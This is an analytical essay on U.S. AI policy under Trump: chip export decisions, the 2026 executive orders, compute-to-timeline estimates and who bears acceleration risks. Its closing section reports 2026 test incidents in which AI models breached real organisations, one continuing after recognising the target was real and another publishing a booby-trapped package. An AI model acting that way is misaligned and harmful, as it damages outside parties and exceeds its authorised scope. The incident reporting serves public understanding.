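DeepSeek released R1, a model that could compete with leading American ones, on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order. Investors panicked a week later, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. Sacks then cited R1 as proof that "President Trump was right to rescind the Biden EO", which he said had "hamstrung" American companies regardless of whether China would do the same to its own.

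Trump had promised the repeal in December 2023, more than a year before Washington was worried about DeepSeek. Sacks was defending a decision Trump had already made, and Trump's reasons had more to do with speech and regulation than with China. The timing rules out DeepSeek as the cause, but an older fear of China could still have contributed. If that fear had mattered much, though, Republicans would probably have mentioned China in the AI passage of their 2024 platform.

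Others drew different lessons from DeepSeek's model. Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Supporters of export controls thought DeepSeek would have done even better with more chips, and wanted the controls tightened. The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that the company had evaded the controls by buying Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore.

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a chip that Nvidia had made for China to comply with the 2022 export controls. Washington banned sales of the H800 only in October 2023, so DeepSeek could have bought the chips legally before then. This possibility is missing from the dilemma that Phenomenal World saw for supporters of the controls, in which either the controls had worked and China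 could innovate without American chips, or they had failed and DeepSeek had obtained the chips illegally. Because DeepSeek had H800s, its success is weak evidence of how a Chinese company would manage with no good American chips at all.

DeepSeek may have had more influence on the Action Plan's support for American open models, because Chinese companies were setting the standard for open models by the summer of 2025. But this preference was not new either, since Vance had favoured open models before he became vice president.

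### Selling chips to the rival

Chip policy is a harder test of sincerity, because here beating China and pleasing American business could conflict.

| Date | Decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| 2023 and 2024 | Further controls | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
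| July 2025 | Return to H20 sales | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class chips, in place of a presumption of denial | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The April 2025 rule is good evidence of real concern about China, because a president who only wanted to help business would not have imposed a rule that forced Nvidia to write off billions of dollars' worth of chips. But Trump dropped the ban three months later, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied him personally. Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips. Phenomenal World points out that in March 2025, when the White House was collecting ideas for its Action Plan, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to leading American hardware.

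Security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration called the reversal "a strategic misstep". The government had other things to gain. It was trying to reach a trade deal with Beijing, which controls much of the world's supply of rare earth minerals, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

Allowing H200 sales went further, because the H200 is a much more powerful chip than the H20. A January 2026 rule permitted these sales to eligible Chinese customers under certain conditions, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). If officials had believed that a lead of a few months in AI would decide the balance of power, they would have had strong reason to block the sales.

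Sacks answered this objection by defining victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which makes every chip sold to China a gain. Transformer also quotes Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, who dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction". Officials who do not expect AGI soon have less reason to withhold chips, so the sales were consistent with what these two men believed. But Sacks's definition could justify either banning a chip or selling it, so Huang's lobbying and the trade talks better explain why the administration banned the chip in April and allowed its sale in July.

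Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The word was offensive in China, which Britain once forced to accept opium. But Chinese officials soon told companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip and later, according to Phenomenal World, banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether.

In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again. "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access", published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explained that the new licence requirement covered advanced chips used to supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without having to import them. The rule cost Nvidia and its customers business, and fear of Chinese AI is the most natural explanation. The rule also does not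 flatly contradict the H200 decision, since both put sales to China under official review.

Jin and colleagues offer some evidence that chip controls changed what Chinese developers do. They looked at how often developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, copied projects related to language models. Around major American policy decisions, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. This fits Huang's warning that China would respond to the controls by building its own ecosystem. But it is only a correlation, and a popular model released in the same weeks could have had a similar effect.

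### The reversals of 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic limited the release of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability, because it feared attacks on critical infrastructure. White House officials then drafted an order that would let developers give the government early access to such models. Under the draft, agencies would also strengthen their own networks, and there would be a Treasury-led clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

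*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May, then called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, had phoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on concerns that a voluntary system could turn into compulsory licensing, slow American companies down and hand China the lead.

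Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of America's lead over China and everyone else. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave a blunter reason, that Trump "just hates regulation". The source may have been guessing at Trump's motives or had a reason to belittle the order. But the remark fits Trump's record on AI better than a sudden worry about China does, because the draft was voluntary and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

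The industry was divided. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had joined Sacks in persuading the White House to stop the order, although PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly denied pressing for this. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the voluntary system. Semafor's sources thought the opponents had succeeded because officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff already wanted to accelerate AI.

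On 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a nearly identical order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes. The government would get up to 30 days of early access instead of 90, and the commerce secretary joined the officials who had to be consulted. Some in the industry had wanted only 14 days.

China had not fallen behind in those twelve days, and Trump's language had not changed. The signed order opens with his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He talked about American leadership both when he rejected the order and when he signed it, so that talk cannot explain why he changed his mind. He was under pressure to sign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly part of a White House faction that took the risks from frontier models seriously, and Steve Bannon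 and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement had called for mandatory testing.

The race argument may have helped cut the access period by 60 days. That would be a real but limited effect, and it is hard to separate from a company's ordinary wish to start selling a finished product sooner.

Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, called the order a fundamental shift from a hands-off approach. Frazier and Rozenshtein considered the draft about as mild as a serious response could be. Cameron is right that the administration changed direction, but the change was small because developers could still refuse to take part. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the administration also circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body of frontier AI companies, but that the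 draft stalled.

By September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety, but Trump refused. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump saw AI leadership as central to the competition with China, and that he and his allies dismissed the companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving. His refusal is evidence against the view that the administration simply does what AI companies ask.

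The China argument is also most convincing for this decision. Repealing a reporting duty gains little time against a rival, but if American labs slow down and Chinese ones don't, their lead shrinks. A president who sincerely wanted to stay ahead would hesitate to slow American labs down, whatever he thought of regulation in general.

The natural answer to that worry is to ask China to slow down too. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Liu cites, the two governments had been considering official talks on AI earlier in the year, with Bessent leading the American side. But by 2 October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). He instead announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six major American technology companies.

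Someone who believes, as Dodge and Hochberg do, that China would cheat on any agreement can oppose both a slowdown and a treaty without contradiction. But talks would have been a way to find out, with little effort, whether inspections could work. Trump's rejection of them suggests that he did not want to slow down even if China did.

### Which explanation fits which decision

A change of party best explains why Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. It also fits later behaviour in Congress, where in September 2026 some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until legislators had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Democrats had also talked about beating China, so party predicts a politician's view of safety rules better than race framing does. Party is less useful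 for predicting positions on state AI laws, where many Republicans opposed Trump, or on chips, where Biden built on a policy from Trump's first term.

Ideology overlaps with party, but it explains more of the policy's details. Trump's dislike of AI rules predates ChatGPT by at least two years. In November 2020, his budget office told agencies to avoid regulation that would needlessly hold AI back. Ideology is also the only explanation that fits the order against "woke AI", which added a requirement for American developers.

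Lobbying is a better explanation when one company wanted one specific thing, as Nvidia did with the H20, than for the industry as a whole. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as Altman did personally, but that was a tiny share of the $239 million it raised, and the donors did not all want the same policy. Trump's appointments probably mattered more, because they brought in people who already wanted AI to move faster. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI.

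Investment best explains the support for data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone were spending about $320 billion in 2025, and a president would gain from being associated with that much construction even without a race with China.

| Decision | Best explanation | Likely effect of the China argument |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the 2023 order | Party and ideology | Little; Sacks added it afterwards |
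| Order on "woke AI" | Ideology | Almost none |
| Campaign against state AI laws | Ideology and lobbying | Main public reason by late 2025, but too weak to win over Congress |
| Support for data centres | Investment | Some added urgency |
| Chip controls of 2022, April 2025 and November 2026 | Fear of Chinese AI | Probably decisive |
| H20 and H200 sales | Lobbying and trade | A new definition of winning |
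| Postponement in May 2026 | Ideology and lobbying | Trump's public reason |
| Order of June 2026 | Alarm about Mythos | Perhaps a shorter access period |
| Refusal of a slowdown in September 2026 | Ideology, investment and fear of Chinese AI | Possibly decisive |

The decisions that most clearly depended on fear of China were restrictions on American companies, which lost sales as a result. Officials usually had another sufficient reason for deregulation.

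These comparisons cover only actual decisions. Race framing may have had a larger effect by deterring people from making proposals at all. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on international governance at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy". Her claim is plausible but almost impossible to test, because people seldom record the ideas they abandon.

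At least one sign of such an effect comes from China. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant said that the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

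## Whether the policy shift brings advanced AI closer

Officials who want to speed up AI may still fail. When Trump took office, American developers were already expanding about as fast as they could get chips and electricity, and some of the new administration's policies made data centres more expensive and foreign researchers harder to hire.

### What counts as a timeline effect

A policy's timeline effect is the difference between the date AI of a stated capability arrives and the date it would have arrived under the earlier policy. If AGI arrives in March 2030 and would otherwise have arrived that June, the policy shift brought it three months closer. Nobody can observe the June date, so every estimate of the effect depends on a guess about what would have happened under the earlier policy.

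Any estimate is partly a guess about what policy would have been without the shift. The simplest baseline is Biden's rules as they stood on 20 January 2025. But a Democratic administration would probably have finished its reporting rule, and it might have gone further in 2026, when Mythos alarmed even some of Trump's officials. Compared with those stricter rules, the shift could have sped up advanced AI by more.

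The answer also depends on whether advanced AI counts as having arrived when a lab can use it or when the public can. If a rule makes a company wait 30 days before releasing a finished model, the public gets the model 30 days later, but the company's own researchers can use it straight away. Once AI does much of the work of improving AI, the date inside the lab matters more.

A government can bring advanced AI closer by removing a delay, helping developers get more computing power, or making research more productive. Removing a delay saves at most the length of that delay, unless each new generation of models would have faced it again. Faster research can save much more time because the gain accumulates every year.

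### How much the 2023 order slowed developers

The 2023 order caused very little regulatory drag, meaning the delay or cost that rules impose on AI development. Companies had to report on large training runs, but they did not have to wait for a reply before starting a run or releasing the resulting model, and their staff could write the reports during training.

Frontier training runs take months, and Epoch AI found that their length had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a competitor that started later with better chips and methods could overtake the developer. Under the Commerce Department's proposed quarterly reporting schedule, even a nine-month run would have required three or four reports.

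The department expected the whole industry to spend 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork, which would cost $1 million at $200 an hour. Anthropic alone spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it for research and development, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That is about $49 million a day, so a year of reporting by the whole industry would cost about as much as Anthropic spent on computing every half hour. Anthropic was much smaller when Biden signed the order, but even in 2023 it spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure, or more than $1 million a day. Even if the department had underestimated the work tenfold, the cost of reporting would still be small compared with spending on computing.

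By 2026 the order's threshold would also have missed many important models. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations (Kaplan, 2026). That figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were still above the threshold. If so, Anthropic would have had to report on those models but not on most of its releases.

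While the order was in force, almost no model reached its reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. The first that Epoch AI estimates exceeded it is xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, a month after the repeal. Companies also had to report training runs they were planning, so the requirement had some force, but it is hard to find a model that it could have delayed.

A fixed compute threshold covers less each year because algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 5 × 10^23 three years later. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that the company has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, even though he expects the change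 to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). Anthropic has long favoured some regulation and may gain goodwill from asking for more, but it would be unlikely to volunteer for reporting if it found reporting a serious obstacle.

### Abiri's case that rules cost little, and the industry's reply

Abiri thinks the trade-off between safety rules and speed is mostly an illusion, and much of his evidence comes from other industries. British financial regulators let companies test new products under supervision, which cut the time to authorisation by 40% compared with the usual process. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress modernised the approval system. He also cites an analysis of 58 studies that found environmental rules tended to encourage innovation. Another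 of his sources is the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on its capital markets, bankruptcy law, immigration policy and labour markets.

The finance and drug examples compare a good approval process with a worse one, so they don't show that a company moves faster with an approval process than with none, which is the comparison that matters to an AI developer. To support his case about AI, Abiri also cites a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, but they were talking about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. His IBM example is more relevant. The company more than halved the time it took to clear data for use after it adopted common standards for recording where data came from. But IBM did this without a law, and other companies could too.

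According to Abiri, the industry replies that compliance takes money and staff away from research, that reviews lasting months are ruinous when models improve so quickly, and that investors and researchers will move to countries with lighter rules. OpenAI told the British government that talent would gather wherever companies build and train AI. The complaint about money is implausible for a company with billions to spend, although it could be true of a start-up. The complaint about delay is stronger. Abiri cites the Chinese search company Baidu, which had to hold back its chatbot Ernie Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed a compulsory security assessment. Most leading Chinese models later passed in weeks, after officials standardised the paperwork.

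Six months would be a large change in when advanced AI arrives. But Baidu needed permission, and federal law has never required American developers to get permission to train or release a model. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois do not create anything like China's approval system either. The shift in federal policy may therefore have saved more time by making a licensing system less likely than by repealing existing rules.

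The same is true of the coordinated slowdown that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported in September 2026. If the companies would have paused for three months with the government's help, Trump's refusal brought advanced AI up to three months closer, far more than the repeal of the 2023 order can have. Companies can still slow down without him. Nesov mentions that Anthropic has postponed its next large pretraining run until January 2027, and links to a list of the company's voluntary actions.

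### How to turn compute into time

Besides changing the rules, officials tried to give developers more computing power. There is a simple way to estimate how much closer that would bring advanced AI.

Researchers use the term "effective compute" for training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method halves the number of operations needed for the same result, every training run that uses it has twice the effective compute. Let *E* be the effective compute of the largest training run today, and let it grow by a factor of *g* each year, so that after *t* years it is *E* × *g*^*t*. Suppose AI of the stated capability needs an amount *T*. Then it arrives when *E* × *g*^*t* = *T*, which means

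*t* = ln(*T*/*E*) / ln *g*.

Now suppose a policy permanently gives developers *k* times as much compute as they would otherwise have had. The starting point becomes *kE*, and the wait becomes

*t* = (ln(*T*/*E*) − ln *k*) / ln *g*.

The difference between the two waits is the time gained:

*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*.

Nobody knows how much compute AGI takes, but estimating the gain doesn't require that figure, because both *T* and *E* have dropped out.

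The value of *g* has to come from data. Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress by combining many benchmarks into one capability score. To isolate the effect of compute, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes. The score rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Frontier models were improving by 0.297 points a year more than their extra compute could explain. Without better algorithms, a developer would have needed about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)) to get that yearly improvement.

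So *g* would be about 6 if developers' compute stopped growing, but it is still growing. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Multiplying six by Anthropic's four gives a *g* of 24. Spending is an imperfect measure of training compute, because chips improve for the same price and companies use many of them to serve customers. But Epoch AI estimates directly that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would make *g* 30, and that gives nearly the same answers as 24.

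| Lasting change in compute | Time gained if *g* = 6 | Time gained if *g* = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 19 days | 11 days |
| 50% more | 2.7 months | 1.5 months |
| 2 times as much | 4.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 5 times as much | 10.8 months | 6.1 months |
| 16 times as much | 18.6 months | 10.5 months |

Doubling the compute of all American frontier AI developers would be an enormous achievement for any government, yet at current growth rates it would bring advanced AI forward by less than three months. The faster AI is already improving, the less time a given boost saves, because the industry would soon have reached the same point without it.

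These figures are rough. Ho and colleagues' estimates for the three Llama families ranged from no yearly improvement in algorithms to a fiftyfold one. With compute growing fourfold a year, a doubling would be worth between seven weeks and six months. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues that algorithms improve more than fiftyfold a year, although one commenter thought the post's estimate too high and an older estimate of threefold too low.

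### When the formula understates the gain

Extra compute probably speeds up research as well as making training runs bigger, but the formula includes only the effect on training runs. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capabilities, yet still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work.

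A change in the pace of research matters much more than a one-off boost. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) tracks progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, and forecasts when that length will reach a month. The forecast date would slip by 0.6 years if models could manage tasks only half as long as measured, but by 4.8 years if the length took twice as long to double.

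*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models investment in compute as also driving algorithmic progress, so that capabilities grow in proportion to the growth of compute. Under OpenAI's own projection of its future compute, which slows down, the model delays some milestones by years. For example, AI that can complete month-long tasks 80% of the time arrives seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. If the model is right, a government that kept compute growing at its old rate through the late 2020s would make advanced AI arrive much sooner. But the model assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute, and by late 2026 the possibility that they could looked considerably more serious than it had a year earlier.

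In a middle case, a policy permanently doubles compute for both training and research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling research compute then makes software progress about 37% faster. If AGI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, which would take 2.9 years at *g* = 24, the policy would bring AGI about eight months sooner, compared with 2.6 months from doubling training compute alone. This estimate is probably high because it doesn't account for the chance that good ideas get harder to find.

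Another reason to expect more than the formula gives is that many algorithmic improvements work better at a large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Extra compute would then also make the algorithms better, so the two factors in *g* are not fully separate. All of these corrections raise the value of extra compute, but they matter only if the government's policies produced extra compute.

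### Whether policy has added compute

Faster permits make data centres open earlier rather than adding a fixed percentage of compute. If every American data centre, now and in future, opened three months early, developers would always have the compute they would otherwise have had three months later. With compute growing fourfold a year, that is about 41% more. By the formula, AI would arrive about 1.3 months sooner. The gain is less than three months because algorithms would be no further along.

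Even this overstates the effect of the July 2025 order on permits, which could do little for Stargate's first site and does not address the grid connections and local approvals that delay many others. The order may speed up AI development by a few weeks by the end of the decade, but it can hardly have affected the models of 2026.

Public money has done little so far. Congress has funded no AGI programme, and Trump's order on the Genesis Mission came with no money. The tax deduction for new equipment probably helped more. For a profitable company that pays tax at 21%, borrows at 8% and would otherwise have spread the deduction evenly over five years, deducting everything at once is worth about 3% of the equipment's price. If the company spends all of that on more equipment, the gain is three to six days.

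The administration's largest contribution may have been to encourage private investors. Trump hosted Stargate's launch at the White House and has defended data centres since, signalling to lenders that the government would not stand in the way. But the effect is hard to see in total computing figures, which show no obvious jump when he took office. Anthropic's computing bill has risen about fourfold a year since 2023, under both presidents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

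Policy could have had an effect even if the trend held steady, because growth might otherwise have slowed. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons AI might fall behind its trend, along with shortages of chips or energy. If the government made investors more confident and regulation less likely, it may have helped sustain growth, though nobody can say by how much.

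### What a national project could gather

The largest plausible effect would have come from a national "AI Manhattan Project", which Congress never funded. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much compute the American government could assemble if it pooled private companies' chips and spent as large a share of the economy as the Apollo programme did at its peak. That share would be about $244 billion a year.

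Berg and Ho estimated the size of the training run in two ways. Given the prices and expected improvement of Nvidia's chips, spending that sum for three years would pay for a 100-day run of about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. If Nvidia's sales continued on trend, America would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a chip widely used for AI training, which would allow a run of about 3 × 10^29. Their final estimate was 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027, some 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and about two years earlier than otherwise expected. The largest run in Epoch AI's published findings, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26.

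The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho did not think this would stop the project, because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first.

But "two years ahead" refers to the size of the training run, not to how much sooner AGI would come. Epoch AI had assumed that training compute grows fourfold a year, so two years of growth is a factor of 16. With *g* at 24, that would bring a given capability forward by about ten and a half months. Pooling existing chips without new spending would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, which Berg and Ho count as about a year of scaling. By the same conversion, this would bring a capability forward by five or six months.

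Even those numbers are best treated as upper limits. Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support, and point out that a rush to buy chips would drive up prices. A war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons for such a project, could cut off the chip supply. Engineers also need time to test each step up in scale, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and work than the company expected.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so the project could have gathered plenty from outside the main labs. But much of that compute was serving customers, and diverting it would have disrupted their service. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also expects the top labs to capture a much larger share within a few years, which would reduce what a government gains by pooling compute in one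 of them.

### Policies that pull the other way

The administration did several things it would have avoided if speed had been its top priority. In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on goods from nearly every country, and only later that month exempted computers and most chips, the most expensive part of a data centre. The exemption did not cover steel and aluminium, on which tariffs reached 50% in June, or many copper products, on which tariffs began in August. Data centres need these metals for their frames, cables and cooling systems, and factories need them to make transformers.

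If tariffs made a data centre 5% more expensive and budgets stayed the same, developers would get about 5% less compute, and advanced AI would arrive six to ten days later. The 5% is only an illustration, but an increase of that size would cancel the gain from the tax deduction and is much more than the 2023 order's paperwork can have cost.

Limits on immigration could do more harm because they affect research itself. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, which are for skilled foreign workers. A frontier lab that pays its best researchers millions of dollars can afford the fee, but a university or small start-up often can't. In the formula Tadepalli uses, a permanent 10% loss of research labour slows software progress by almost 6%. Over the same 10,000-fold climb in effective compute, that would delay AGI by about five weeks. The leading labs' actual loss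 of labour is probably much smaller, and AI systems now do part of the work. But some of the people turned away will do their research in China.

Cuts to public research take longer to affect AI progress. The National Science Foundation cancelled more than a thousand grants in 2025, and Trump's budget for the following year proposed to cut the agency by more than half, but Congress rejected most of that cut. Universities train the people whom AI companies hire, but a student who loses a place in 2025 would have finished a doctorate around 2031. The cuts will barely have changed the date of AGI if it arrives before then, but if it takes until the 2040s, they could matter more than anything the administration did to speed up permits.

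While chips are scarce, Nvidia's sales to China may leave fewer for American developers. Letting those sales resume probably slowed American AI development slightly and helped China's more than that.

### Whether American haste speeds up China

Faster American progress can speed up Chinese AI even if the Chinese government doesn't change its plans. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open model at hacking tasks and performed about as well as the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier. If Chinese developers stay six or seven months behind, a policy that brings American AI forward by two months would do the same for Chinese AI, leaving America's lead unchanged and giving everyone two months less to prepare.

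To widen America's lead, a policy would have to help American developers without helping Chinese ones. More compute might do this, since China has little of it, but repealing a safety rule does not. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese companies can learn a new method from an American model, but they may not be able to train anything as large.

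China might also speed up out of fear. Abiri writes that Chinese companies responded to American chip controls by stockpiling chips, renting computing power abroad and investing in their own technology. But they were reacting to being denied chips, and would have had the same reason to do so if American officials had never spoken of a race. The effect of talk of a race is harder to find. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke reported in 2025 that there was no sign of a large Chinese state project to build AGI, months after the Commission had publicly called for an American one.

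If Beijing started such a project, the shortage of advanced chips would limit it at first. But Beijing could still gain several months by pooling the chips its companies already have, as Berg and Ho imagined America doing. That is about as much time as all the American measures so far could plausibly have gained, and probably more.

### What rapid progress in 2026 can show

AI improved quickly in 2026, and supporters of the administration might understandably credit its policies. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) studied OpenAI's record of how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

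Nothing in American policy that February explains the break. The 2023 order had been revoked a year earlier, and the permit order was too recent to have produced many working data centres. Better prediction is also only part of what makes a model capable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, against 149 for o3, which had learned to reason through problems in later training. Measures of capability also did not speed up as much as OpenAI's prediction scores did, according to the same report.

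Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, when its index of the best models began to rise almost twice as fast as before. It is hard to credit deregulation for this, because Biden was president and his executive order on AI was in force. The likely cause was the arrival of models trained to reason step by step, which had little to do with either president.

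AI is now speeding up its own development, which makes the effect of policy even harder to isolate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year. By Tadepalli's account, the evaluators attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra computing power that Anthropic gave its researchers. A smaller share for AI leaves more room for a policy effect, since governments can influence the supply of compute, but only if Anthropic would have had less compute under Biden's policies.

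Better evidence would be a specific delay that a specific policy removed, such as a data centre that opened months early because a federal agency dropped a review. Comparing countries could also help. Chinese developers never had to comply with Biden's order, so if it had held American companies back, their lead should have grown after the repeal. In 2026 the best open models, many of them Chinese, were still only months behind. This is some evidence against a large effect, but it isn't decisive, because followers who copy the leader speed up when the leader does.

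## Who bears the risks of acceleration

A policy that brings advanced AI forward by only a few weeks can still change who bears the losses when something goes wrong. Trump's officials removed duties from AI companies, attacked state laws and encouraged a building boom, so other people may now bear losses that would have fallen on those companies.

### Moving a risk and adding to it

Risk shifting is a change in who bears a harm or its cost, whether or not the total changes. Suppose a data centre needs a $100 million substation that nobody else will use. If the utility spreads the cost over two million customers, each pays $50 and the company pays almost nothing. The substation costs the same either way, so the only change is who pays for it.

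A risk can also grow without shifting to anyone else. A company that leaves out backup cooling might raise the chance of ruining $500 million worth of its own chips from 1% to 3%. Its expected loss would rise from $5 million to $15 million.

A developer can gain by skipping a safety measure even when the expected loss to others is larger. Suppose a developer saves $1 million by not monitoring a hacking test, and the chance that its model breaks into an outside company and does $50 million of damage rises from 1% to 5%. The outside company's expected loss goes up by $2 million. Together, the two companies are $1 million worse off on average, but the developer is $1 million better off unless it has to compensate the victim. The threat of a lawsuit could give the developer a reason to monitor the test, but only if victims can find out what happened and prove who did it.

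It also matters whether people agreed to a risk and share in the gains. An investor in an AI company usually meets both conditions, but the customers who paid for the substation had no say and may get nothing from it.

### The public and other companies

Since the repeal of the 2023 order, no federal rule has required developers to report the results of their tests of a model's hacking ability. In 2026, some of those tests harmed outsiders.

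In mid-July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure, but it did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its own models had done it during a test. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in how Hugging Face processes data, and the agents then moved deeper into its systems, taking tens of thousands of actions over a weekend.

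The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a testing contractor, the machines were online. Three models then broke into the systems of three real organisations:

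- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised at some point that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further in.
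- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

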